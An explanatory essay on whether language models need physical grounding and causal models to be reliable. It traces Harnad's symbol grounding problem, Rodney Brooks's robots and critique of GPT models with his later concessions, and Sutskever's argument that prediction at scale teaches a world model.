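# Physical grounding and causal understanding as requirements for reliable AI: the embodiment critique of language models

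## What grounding, embodiment and causal models mean

The embodiment critique of language models is that a system trained on text has no connection to the world its words describe, so people cannot rely on it in that world without human help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of its leading advocates. Researchers who improve models mainly by scaling (using more data, more computation and larger networks) reply that a system can predict enough data well only by learning to model the world that produced the data.

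### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its makers split text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word or a piece of a rare one. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the glass fell off the table and", a well-trained network gives "broke" a high probability and "sang" a very low one.

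Training raises the probability that the network gives to the token that did come next. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the training algorithm tries to make this average loss as small as it can:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, the sum runs over every position t in the text, and p is the probability the network gives to the actual token, given all the tokens before it. If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and if it gives only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. After each batch of text, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The formula has terms only for tokens, not for glasses or tables. The text is also fixed in advance, so a bad guess raises the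 loss but doesn't change the text that follows.

This stage, pre-training, produces a network that continues text. Several more stages turn it into a product. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of models that handle several kinds of data, lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and notes that developers largely adopted this sequence from text-only models. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the network writes whole answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may reflect which of two answers people preferred, or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the abilities of a large one. In reinforcement learning, unlike pre-training,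 the network's own output has consequences, and where the task involves tools or software, what the network does at one step can change what it reads at the next.

Developers now train models on images, audio and video as well as text, because they want models that can interpret pictures and sound. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the same ranges for text and images, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists images, audio and video in the pre-training data of Gemini 3 Pro. An objection to systems trained "only on text" is therefore out of date if taken literally, though less so than the totals suggest.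 The OpenAI model's output is text, and audio and video enter its training corpus partly as text, in the form of transcripts, captions and metadata. Photographs and films are also recordings of what someone else chose to capture.

### The symbol grounding problem

Grounding is a connection between a system's internal symbols or states and the things in the world they are about. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, is the classic account of how a system might lack it. Harnad was writing about symbolic AI, in which a program combines tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. A person can read those tokens as standing for horses or chess moves, but Harnad argued that this meaning is in the reader's head, as is the meaning of the marks in a book.

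Harnad illustrated the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would follow each entry to other characters, and their entries to still others, without finding out what any of them means. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way. They could do so because they already had a first language and experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, and he held that a purely symbolic program is in this position.

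Harnad proposes to end the regress by grounding words in the senses. A system first forms analog copies of its sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, which let it tell two inputs apart. It then learns to filter these copies down to the features that reliably distinguish horses from things that could be mistaken for them, and it attaches a name to the result. Names grounded in this way can be used to ground others by description. For example, a child who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats this last step as a question about the structure of dictionaries. The regress stops once enough of the defining words are grounded in some other way, so the problem as posed does not require sensory contact for every word. The remaining question is how large that starting vocabulary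 must be.

Language models are not symbolic programs, so it takes an argument to show that the grounding problem applies to them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's target was symbolic AI alone, whereas the philosopher John Searle had aimed his earlier Chinese Room argument at neural networks too. Searle imagined following rules so good that his written Chinese replies pass for a native speaker's, even though he understands no Chinese. Harnad even proposed neural networks as the part of the system that would connect names to sensory input. But a network that receives only text has no sensory input to connect names to, and its tokens are as arbitrary as the characters in the dictionary. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates the problem for text, which it describes as ungrounded, just as other symbols are.

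Training on images as well as text weakens the grounding objection but doesn't settle it. A network that learns from pictures of horses alongside the word "horse" has something close to the sensory half of Harnad's scheme, although he warned that a sensory copy alone doesn't mean a horse, any more than a camera image does. Roboticists tend to require more. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, describe the problem as mapping words to "sensorimotor substrates", which involve movement as well as perception, and captioned photographs supply no movement.

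### Situated and embodied machines

Brooks, an engineer, objected to how robots such as Shakey, built by the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, worked. These robots used a camera to build an internal description of their surroundings, planned within that description, and then moved. They were very slow and worked only in places their designers had prepared, which for Shakey meant bare, carefully lit rooms with large painted blocks. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks argued for robots that keep consulting their sensors instead, and he named two properties of such robots.

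A situated system responds directly to its current surroundings rather than to an abstract description of the world. An embodied system has a body and experiences the world through it, so its actions change the world and immediately affect what it senses.

A system can be situated or embodied without being both. Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics*, published the same year, gives the example of an airline reservation system, which is situated because it handles thousands of requests a second and its answers vary as its database changes, but which has no body. An industrial paint-spraying robot of the time had a body and corrected for gravity, but it did not perceive the object in front of it and only ran through its programmed motions. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeated the 1991 definitions and gave a newer example of each combination.

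| | Not embodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| Not situated | A running algorithm that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to cancel its own rotation before a net catches it |
| Situated | A robot face that talks with a person and fits its words, tone and expression to how that person speaks and moves | A warehouse robot that avoids people and vehicles, and goes where a light push on its handle directs it, whatever its load |

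The off-diagonal entries are the thrown robot and the talking face. The robot has a sensor, but it registers only the robot's own motion, and the robot would behave identically in any room with a net. The face has cameras, microphones and a physical presence, but it exchanges no force with its surroundings, which Brooks requires for embodiment.

A language model's place in this table depends on how it is used. A model that answers a question from its parameters alone sits near the divisor algorithm, while one that operates live software, reading the result of each command before issuing the next, sits near the reservation system and is situated to that extent. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments in which researchers can study complete agents with less cost and effort than robots require. Such an agent even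 meets part of the definition of embodiment, because its actions change what it perceives next, although it handles no physical objects.

### World models, causal models and reliability

A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to work out how a situation will unfold. Shakey had an explicit one, a set of logical statements about its rooms that a planning program used to find a sequence of actions. A video game also has one, in the code for its geometry and physics. Nobody writes such a model into a language model, so researchers have to look for one in the network's internal states or infer one from its behaviour. The term has also become less precise, and Brooks complains that the people now promoting world models each have their own convenient understanding of them.

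World models and grounding are different, and a system can have either without the other. A video game's physics engine predicts well but has no contact with anything outside the game. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, had grounding without a world model. It wandered through rooms, found soda cans, picked them up and brought them back. Brooks reports that it kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, so it looked again instead of remembering. His slogan for this approach was "The world is its own best model," though he did allow robots partial models.

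A causal model is a world model that also says what would change if something were deliberately altered. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, and a system that has only observed barometers and storms can use the one to predict the other. Pushing the needle down by hand brings no storm. Setting a variable by action, as opposed to observing the value it happens to take, is an intervention, and a system needs a causal model to predict the result of one. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl's levels of causal knowledge make this distinction precise.)

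Reliability is how consistently a system behaves acceptably across the conditions in which it is used, including rare ones. A system may be able to do a task without doing it reliably. Herbert picked up cans on more than a hundred occasions, but Brooks cites only one run of the whole errand, from search to return, which is very thin evidence that the robot could repeat it reliably. The usual threat to reliability is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those it meets later. Hand-built machines have a similar problem. The Stanford Cart, another early robot, lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun. Brooks wanted his robots to work equally well when visitors or cleaners walked through, when someone rearranged the furniture, when the light changed, and when their sensors drifted out of calibration.

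### Three claims about grounding

People who say AI "needs grounding" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim in the embodiment critique is that without grounding, a system's words mean nothing to the system itself. Harnad and Brooks both made this claim, and Brooks wrote that only physical grounding gives a system's internal processing a place to "bottom out". No test score can settle it, because Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the system's replies are perfect and still denies that it understands. Someone who accepts his argument can therefore keep accepting it however good the models become, and can also trust those models with a great deal of work.

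The claim about competence, that an ungrounded system cannot do certain things at all, is easier to test, because one working system refutes it for the task in question. In 1948, as Brooks recounts, Alan Turing judged that learning languages depended too much on "sense organs and locomotion" to be a practical field for a machine, and recommended games and code-breaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Language models have since learned to write fluently in many languages without locomotion, which refutes the claim for that task. This doesn't settle whether physical skill or knowledge of causes can be learned the same way.

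A critic can also concede that the system does the task reliably on most days, but hold that it will fail without warning when conditions differ from anything in its training data. This claim is plausible only for tasks that outside events can affect. A pocket calculator's digits have no connection to anything in the world, yet it is extremely reliable, because nothing outside it can change the product of seven and eight. Testing the claim requires long records of real use and some reason to attribute the failures to missing grounding rather than to a bad sensor or an ordinary software fault. Brooks gave a related reason for building bodies in 1991, that only an embodied agent is fully validated as able to deal with the real world, but this concerns how designers find out whether a system works. A body exposes problems that a designer can leave out of a simulation, but it does not solve them.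 The Cart had a body and still failed because of the shadows.

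## Rodney Brooks's argument against disembodied models

Brooks's objection to language models grew out of the robots he and his students built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s. Computing power was scarce, and robots that modelled their surroundings used most of it for perception and very little for acting. *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, Fernholz's New York Times profile, recounts that Brooks watched insects and realised they could do far more than his robots with very little brainpower. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks*, he concluded that insects must be organised differently, and he gave up complicated mathematics for simple rules.

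### Control in layers

Robots like Shakey could not move until they had finished sensing, modelling and planning. Brooks instead built controllers in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour by itself. He called this the subsumption architecture. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the three layers of Allen, the first robot to use it.

The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from whatever had returned the echo, and added the forces together:

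F = −k · Σᵢ uᵢ / dᵢ²

Here uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing from the robot towards the i-th object, dᵢ is the distance to that object, and k is a constant. An object one metre away therefore pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. If the total force F passed a threshold, the robot moved in its direction. A separate reflex stopped it when something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurried away.

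The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it produced a random heading, added the avoidance force to it, and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. Brooks calls this suppression. In a later version, each suppressing message blocked the lower layer's wire for two clock ticks, which was 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. An upper layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stopped, the lower layer got the motors back within that time. Allen's stop reflex kept working unchanged while it wandered.

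The third layer used the sonar to find a distant place and steered towards it, suppressing the random heading. Because the avoidance force still affected every command, Allen didn't go exactly where this layer sent it. The bottom layer sent no report when it steered Allen around a chair, so the third layer measured the robot's actual movement from its wheels and corrected the heading.

Herbert, the can-collecting robot, took this independence further, because its behaviours exchanged no messages. The part that found cans drove the robot until its arm faced one, but never signalled to the arm that a can was there. The arm began to move when wheel sensors showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore put a can in Herbert's hand, and the robot would retract its arm as if it had found the can itself.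 A controller that relied on a fixed order of events might have failed here. Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground without a central record of where its body and legs were.

### The physical grounding hypothesis

Brooks drew a general theory from these machines, the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. Its builder has to connect it to the world through sensors and actuators (motors and other devices that act on things), so that it gets all its knowledge from the sensors and expresses all its goals as physical action. Brooks opposed this to the symbol system hypothesis of classical AI, which holds that intelligence operates on symbols and that the reasoning program doesn't need to know what they mean. He dismissed typed input and output, the only kind a text-only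 language model has, as ungrounded.

His engineering argument for the hypothesis underlies the slogan that the world is its own best model. An internal model is a copy that goes out of date. The world is always current and contains every detail, so the designer's task is to make the robot sense it in the right way and often enough. Brooks gives the example of some experiments with the robot Shakey, in which a person known as the "gremlin" secretly moved a block while Shakey was working. Shakey did not perceive the move and at best detected it later, if the change affected what it was doing.

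He also argued from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that moving about and sensing a changing environment are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can do this. He also considered whether progress accelerated because symbols were the decisive invention, which would let AI researchers start with symbols and skip the rest. He rejected this explanation because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own.

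That comparison is good evidence about how to build a mobile robot with the computers of 1990, but little evidence about a system with no body to steer. The evolutionary dates are also weak evidence, because how long an ability took to evolve need not match how hard it is to engineer. Brooks himself wrote in *Intelligence without Reason* that the organisation of the human brain is clearly sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knew whether it was necessary. He called his hypothesis empirical, to be judged by results, though he expected it to cover all of intelligence. He also thought that adding a symbolic reasoner on top of a reactive robot would only postpone the reasoner's problems.

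The same paper contains an early version of his case against language models. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum were planning to enter an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge into a computer by hand, hoping the system could later learn more by reading. Brooks judged the project totally disembodied and predicted that definitions would keep leading to more definitions until the system had some form of body. He wrote that an agent that does not perceive the world and take part in it has only "random symbols".

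### The charge of March 2023

Brooks's *What Will Transformers Transform?* applied this view to language models in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that GPT models cannot reason and have no model of the world. They pick up correlations between words in vast amounts of web text, without any information about how the words connect to the world. He thought many people would be surprised by how capable the models seem with only these correlations, and he wondered whether human language itself has only a tenuous connection to the world.

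Brooks thought a language model's lack of connection to the world would show most clearly if someone attached the model to a robot. The robot would be like a person hearing Klingon, the invented language of an alien species in *Star Trek*, with only the sound to go on. Viewers of the series can at least guess at some of the meaning because they see that Klingons have human form, but a robot receiving words from GPT would have no such help.

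The comparison applies most strongly to a robot that receives only text. Engineers can link words to actions by writing a routine for each command, so that "pick up the can" starts something like Herbert's arm behaviour. The model's output then has physical effects, but the engineers, not the model, have made the connection. Brooks also predicted that GPT models would lead to no worthwhile robot application before 2030, a forecast best considered alongside the evidence on physical skill.

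Brooks doubts that the symbol grounding problem is the right way to think about the matter, and used it in his Klingon argument only because it was "good enough" for that purpose. His doubt may come from his earlier work. Harnad asked how a system's symbols become connected to things, whereas Brooks had found that once he physically connected a robot to the world, he soon had no need for traditional symbols.

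In one example from the 2023 post, someone told ChatGPT that a table didn't fit in a car because "it" was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT chose the table, then agreed that a smaller car might help. In other examples, it failed with ordinal numbers and with quantities below ten. Leading models now answer such questions correctly, so learning from recorded data did not make these failures permanent.

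AI help with programming has changed in the same way. Brooks had asked ChatGPT how to make a 30-year-old software system run on Apple's new M1 processor. In 2023 he wrote that the answer was perfect for the older type of Mac and completely wrong for the new one. In 2026 he recalled instead that ChatGPT had recommended library functions that did not exist. Both may have happened, since each account is brief. He also acknowledged in 2026 that coding assistants had improved rapidly over the previous year and no longer caused programmers this kind of trouble.

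Brooks still makes the general charge that a language model has learned which word is likely to come next rather than facts about the world, and that it therefore produces something that "sounds like an answer". This claim is about how the model produces answers, so if it is true, it would apply even to a model that was almost never wrong. To show that people cannot rely on a language model, Brooks also needs evidence about how often it is wrong and whether anyone notices.

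Brooks's complaint is that a model captures relations among words instead of relations among things. He does not frame this as a complaint about causes, though the word "correlations" may suggest it. The causal complaint is that a model captures what goes together but not what would change under an intervention. That complaint would still apply to a system trained only on footage from street cameras, but Brooks's largely would not, because the system's data are about things.

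Readers have to reconstruct a causal version of Brooks's argument from his robots. He describes an early six-legged machine that learned to walk by trial and error. The controllers on its legs kept track of what the other legs were doing, and a switch on its belly gave negative feedback. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, the flailing turned into a regular gait. The robot learned from the effects of its own interventions, which a fixed collection of text does not offer. This shows that a machine can learn what its actions do by acting, but not that it has to learn this way.

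### From fluency to unreliability

Brooks has never set out his case as a formal argument. Put together from his posts and interviews since 2023, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models use language about as fluently as capable people do.
2. In a person, such fluency usually comes with wider competence. In a language model it does not, because the model has learned how words follow one another and not how they relate to the world.
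3. People judge the model as they would judge a person, so it fails where they do not expect it to.
4. If users cannot foresee a system's failures, they can rely on it only if a person oversees it or its designers restrict it tightly.
5. Therefore a language model needs a person in the loop, or a tight box around it.

Few people would now dispute the first premise. By December 2023, Brooks had accepted in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* that ChatGPT's command of language was good enough for most daily interactions with strangers, as long as nobody probed too deeply.

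The second premise rests on his distinction between performance and competence. Performance is doing one task well, and competence is the wider ability that such success would imply in a person. In *The Myth Buster*, a 2025 Newsweek interview, Brooks gives the example of someone who can explain in English how to get from one place to another. That person can probably also give other directions and hold a conversation in English, but we can't infer the same about a machine that gives directions. His first law of AI, in the 2025 post *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, is that people who see a system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and usually overestimate it wildly.

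Brooks had seen observers overestimate his own robots. He wrote in 1991 that one of them, Herbert, seemed to plan paths and build maps but did neither. His warning against inferring a machine's abilities from its behavior alone is sound. It applies to grounded machines as much as to ungrounded ones, because observers misjudged Herbert even though it had sensors, wheels and an arm.

But the warning shows only that fluency is poor evidence of competence, not that the competence is missing. For that, Brooks appeals to how the models work. Language models, he wrote in 2025, can only predict likely next words, and the researchers who believe that a reasoning system has emerged among the learned weights may have "a bit too much of Narcissus" in them. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about his own machines. In 1991 Brooks quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's observation that anyone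 who looks inside a program finds only "senseless loops and sequences of trivial operations". Brooks concluded that only a system's total behaviour can determine whether it is intelligent. The purposeful behaviour of Allen and Herbert emerged from parts that had no purpose themselves. A defender of language models can claim the same for networks trained to predict words, and whether the claim is true depends on what those networks do and contain.

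The title of the 1990 paper refers to Brooks's reply to people who kept telling him that his robots could not do one thing or another. He said it is unfair to deny an elephant any intelligence worth studying just because it does not play chess. The same defender could argue that it is equally unfair to dismiss a language model because it can't pick up a soda can.

Brooks has better evidence for the third premise, that failures are hard to foresee. He quotes OpenAI's warning, in its documentation for GPT-4, that the model still made up facts, often in ways "more convincing and believable" than earlier models had. If errors become rarer but harder to recognise, people may check less often and miss a larger share of those that remain. A newer model could then be more accurate and still mislead its users more often in the cases that matter. How often this happens depends on users as well as models.

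However, in the same post Brooks describes how people who use machine translation, voice assistants and search engines soon learn what these can and cannot handle. Failures that surprise a new user may not surprise someone with a year's experience, at least until the developer replaces the model. The premise also does not depend on a lack of grounding. Brooks compares training a large network to buying a random horse and hoping to train it to behave well, as opposed to engineering a car. A horse has a body and senses, so by his comparison a fully grounded system can be just as hard to predict.

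The practical part of the fourth premise is hard to fault. Brooks lists products that work because people make up for their failings, such as hospital delivery robots whose remote operators take over when a robot cannot handle a situation. He also came to see how useful an unreliable system can be to someone who knows the subject. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described asking an early GPT model which software libraries might suit a project. The suggestions did not have to be right, because Brockman could take over from there. But Brooks thinks the models are dangerous when users do not know they are being relied on to check the output, which he says will be true of all young children.

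People who filter chatbot output have not always chosen that job. The editor of a science fiction magazine reported that submissions had grown by almost two orders of magnitude between late 2022 and February 2023, mostly because of text from chatbots. Brooks cites the editor as the human filter who kept the system working, but the editor had extra work because other people were using chatbots to save themselves effort.

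The premise is too broad about what counts as a person in the loop. Brooks predicted that successful uses of GPT models would always have one "in some sense", and his examples include remote operators, people who type queries into search engines, and people who look at AI-generated pictures. If a user with a question is enough, almost every tool ever made has a person in the loop, and the conclusion is nearly trivial. The claim is worth testing only if it requires a person who can catch errors before they do harm.

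Software can also catch some errors. In the 2026 version of the story about the M1 processor, the linker, a program that joins pieces of code together, rejected the functions ChatGPT had invented. Brooks could reply that a linker is part of the box. He predicts that such surrounding mechanisms will determine which language models are useful, and coding assistants, which he calls a narrow field, fit that prediction quite well. But a box that lets a model write a great variety of working programs is not very tight, and "box" then describes good engineering more than a limit on what models can do.

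Grounding therefore has a smaller role in this argument than it first seems to. Only the second premise uses it, to explain why the models lack competence, while the third and fourth would apply to any system that makes convincing mistakes. Newsweek makes the connection more directly when it summarizes Brooks's view as being that the models' "lack of grounding means humans will always be in the loop". Brooks himself is quoted as calling the models "bullshitters until we can ground them in reality, a truth", which doesn't specify a body. The design he recommends in the interview doesn't have one either. A language model would interpret what a person wants, and other modules that obey guardrails would carry it out.

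### A missing model and a world to consult

In 1991 Brooks argued that a robot can act competently without a complete internal model of the world, and in 2023 he criticised GPT models for having no model of the world. Critics read the earlier papers, especially *Intelligence without Representation*, as rejecting all internal representation. Brooks called this a misreading. He had rejected complete, central symbolic models but allowed partial models that served a particular task.

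Brooks's robot Toto had a map, but no separate program that read the map and drew up a route. Toto wandered around offices, and whenever its sonar detected a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a free piece of its control network began to represent that place and linked itself to the pieces for neighbouring places. To send the robot somewhere, another part of the controller activated the piece for the destination. The activation spread along the links to the piece for Toto's current position, where it indicated which way to go. Brooks concluded that such robots could make predictions and plans.

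This means Brooks isn't flatly contradicting himself, but it doesn't explain why a model of the world should matter so much for language models. The best explanation is probably that Allen and Herbert needed no stored description of a room because they could sense the room many times a second. A language model that answers from its parameters alone can't do this, so if it has no internal model either, it has nothing to keep its answers in line with the facts. This is a reconstruction of Brooks's reasoning, but it fits everything he says about the robots.

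If Brooks's argument is right, it has less force against some uses of language models than others. A model that reads a file before editing it, or runs a program and reads the error message, can check its surroundings again much as the robot Herbert did, within the kind of software environment that *Intelligence without Robots* proposed. This access to its surroundings protects the system from stale information, and for many tasks, such as finding a missing library function, it does not require wheels, an arm or sonar.

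The reconstruction also makes the 2023 claim harder to establish. Brooks accepted partial models in robots, so his statement that GPT models have *no* model of the world must mean that they lack even a partial one. One well-documented counterexample would refute that claim. Brooks has since called adding world models to language models and robots a reasonable aim, though he thinks it "wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars learning a world model from a video game whose source code already contains it.

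### What Brooks conceded

Brooks's doubts about his own position go back to his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, in which he answered Searle's Chinese Room argument. He agreed that the person following the rules does not understand Chinese, but argued that the whole system of person, rules and notes might. He also called the example misleading because a person would need decades to follow so many rules, and conclusions about something slowed down by a factor of billions may not hold for a computer running at full speed.

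ChatGPT is much like the Chinese Room, and it runs at full speed. Brooks typed a question in Chinese about the artist Ai Weiwei and received what Chinese speakers told him was a good answer. In December 2023, he admitted that his 2002 argument would require him to say that ChatGPT understands Chinese. He still denied that it does, because he does not think a machine without physical grounding can understand in the way people do. He acknowledged that his old and new selves were not "intellectually coherent".

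Brooks also gave up a prediction. He and others had argued that a program like ChatGPT could not consistently perform at a level that seemed human, because human language rests on so much that is not language. He wrote that those arguments were now "challenged or broken" and that he didn't yet know how to fix them. He returned to the point in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025, writing that language models had succeeded with no direct experience of anything but language, and without the grounding that "everyone had expected" them to need. He called this "head spinning for most researchers, including me".

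The concession seriously weakens the physical grounding hypothesis. In 1990 Brooks had made grounding a requirement for intelligence and expected language to come easily to a system that could already move and sense. Machines acquired language without grounding, so the hypothesis is wrong at least about fluent language. He could defend it by excluding fluent language from intelligence, but then he would have to say which abilities still count, and the hypothesis would no longer make the prediction that made it interesting.

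Despite this, Brooks could still be right that language models do not understand, because no test score could refute that claim. He could also still be right that people cannot rely on them without help, though evidence can test that claim. He still finds that language models have a strong tendency to confabulate, or make things up. The record of real use would have to show whether this is common enough and hidden enough to require constant oversight, and whether his reading of stalled driverless taxis is correct.

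Brooks also makes a new claim, that learning from data worked because engineers prepared the data in ways that reflect human senses. His clearest case is speech recognition. Before a typical system learns from a microphone's signal, software samples the sound, for example 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that help to distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, and separates each frame into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineering, where people had worked out which parts of a voice signal a distant listener needs to understand it. Brooks makes a similar case about image labelling and language models, against the computer scientist Richard Sutton's view that researchers should leave human knowledge out.

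This differs from his 1990 view that the system itself had to have sensors and actuators. A speech recogniser needs only designers who know what human hearing requires, so its grounding, if that is the right word, is second-hand. Under the newer claim, a system without a body can benefit from information about human bodies, provided that someone has put it into the data. Physical skill is then the strongest case for the older argument because, as Brooks points out, nobody has a comparable record of what human hands feel.

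Brooks has a commercial interest in part of this dispute. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled carts that work alongside people in warehouses, and he uses its Carter robot as his example of a machine that is both situated and embodied. He reports that investors have asked why the company bothers, since they expect humanoid robots to take over most human jobs within two years. A buyer or investor who accepts that machines will need people beside them has a reason to prefer his product. His main ideas are decades older than the carts, and he has published concessions that weaken them, so his commercial interest is a poor explanation of his view of language. It matters more for his forecasts about humanoid robots, though his opponents on that question have interests too. One critic quoted by Fernholz, who says that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity, is the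 chief technology officer of a company that makes humanoids.

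## The reply that prediction at scale teaches a model of the world

Researchers who favour scaling can accept Brooks's description of how a language model learns and still reject his conclusion, because they think sufficiently accurate prediction requires a model of the world. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made this case in March 2023, the same month as Brooks's post on GPT models.

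### Text as a projection of the world

Sutskever made the argument in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. He reasoned that people write about events, each other and what they want, so many regularities in text reflect regularities outside it. He called text a "projection of the world". He argued that to predict text well, a network has to compress it by finding patterns that account for many passages at once, and that the best compression represents the process that produced the text. He agreed that the network learns statistical correlations, but later in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that learning them well enough requires understanding what in the world creates them.

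Sutskever's example is a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the network has to predict the name. Grammar narrows the choice to a name, and word counts favour the characters who appear most often. To do better, a predictor has to connect the clues. He argued that a network that gets better at predicting such words understands the text better.

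He also had some evidence that learning to predict can teach a model things nobody has labelled. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit in it that tracked whether a review was favourable. The reviews weren't labelled as favourable or unfavourable during this training, but the distinction helped the network predict the next character because pleased and angry customers choose different words.

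Antikythera's *Transformers*, a book chapter by a Google researcher, gives the example of someone who drops a bowling ball on a violin and has to get "it" repaired. A Spanish translator must choose between *repararlo*, which refers to the violin, and *repararla*, which refers to the ball. English grammar allows either reading, so the translator has to know which object would break. Google Translate chooses correctly. The chapter calls next-word prediction "AI complete", meaning that a system would need general intelligence to do it reliably in every case.

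If this is right, it answers Brooks's complaint that a language model can only predict likely next words. The network is trained to predict the next word, but that doesn't tell us how it does so. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that a human brain, described at the same level, also predicts its next sensory input.

### Prediction measured in bits

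The link between prediction and compression is exact. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a trained network. At each position in a text, both can calculate the same probabilities for the next token, so the sender only has to transmit enough information to pick out the actual one. With an ideal code, a token x with probability p(x) needs

length(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits

This is the training loss in different units. Dividing a loss in natural logarithms by 0.693 gives the number of bits, so lowering the loss and shortening the message are the same task.

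In a detective novel with eight suspects, the cost of the culprit's name depends on how well the network has followed the plot:

| Predictor | Probability given to the culprit | Loss | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all eight suspects alike | 0.125 | 2.08 | 3 bits |
| Has ruled out six of them | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 bit |
| Is 90% sure of one suspect, and right | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.15 bits |
| Is 90% sure of one suspect, and wrong | 0.014 | 4.25 | 6.1 bits |

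The confident predictor divides its remaining 10% equally among the other seven suspects. If it is right nine times out of ten, its average loss is 0.75 bits, less than that of the predictor that narrowed the field to two. If it is right only half the time, its average loss is 3.1 bits, more than if it had ignored the plot. A network trained to minimize this loss therefore does best when it is confident only where its confidence is justified.

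The best compression of a file might represent the process that produced it. For example, suppose a file has a million lines like "417 + 286 = 703", in which a computer chose both three-digit numbers at random. Any predictor needs about 20 bits per line for the two numbers. A predictor that has learned only how often each sum occurs needs another 10.5 bits for the answer, or about 1.3 megabytes over the whole file. A predictor that can add needs no more bits for the answer, and the instructions for addition take up a few hundred bytes at most. A table of all 810,000 possible sums would also predict every answer, but it would take up about a megabyte. The rule for addition, which produced the answers, is by far the shortest description.

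Training doesn't penalise a network for having many parameters, so a large network could memorise text instead of finding rules. But if the network trains on each passage only once, its loss on that passage is measured before it can memorise it. Except on passages copied across the web, the network can then lower its total loss only by learning patterns that carry over to new text.

Following the plot reduces the total loss very little, however. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and a good predictor's loss averages 3 bits per token. Cutting the loss on the culprit's name from 3 bits to 1 removes 2 bits out of 300,000. A network gains far more from learning spelling, grammar and style, so it will probably learn those first. The argument needs scale partly because a network has to exhaust these easier gains before much of its remaining improvement can come from modelling what the text describes.

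### Where good prediction can fall short

Sutskever's argument is strongest for the best possible compression, but training only finds a good one. Two networks that give the same probabilities throughout the training text have the same loss, even if one has learned the underlying process and the other relies on a shortcut that happens to work there. The difference shows only when the networks are given data from a different distribution.

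A reader who knows detective fiction can often guess the culprit without following the clues, because authors rarely make the first suspect guilty. Similarly, a translator could choose the violin in the Spanish sentence simply because people write about repairing violins more often than about repairing bowling balls. By 2019, language models had mastered a standard test of similarly ambiguous sentences, and Antikythera recounts that some researchers took this as a sign that the test was flawed.

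*Jagged Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes a clearer case from 2025. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190. All the models did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so using every number works well until a problem includes an irrelevant one. The models in that study are now old, so the result is little guide to how often current ones make this mistake. But it shows that a network can do well on a familiar kind of text without having learned the process behind it.

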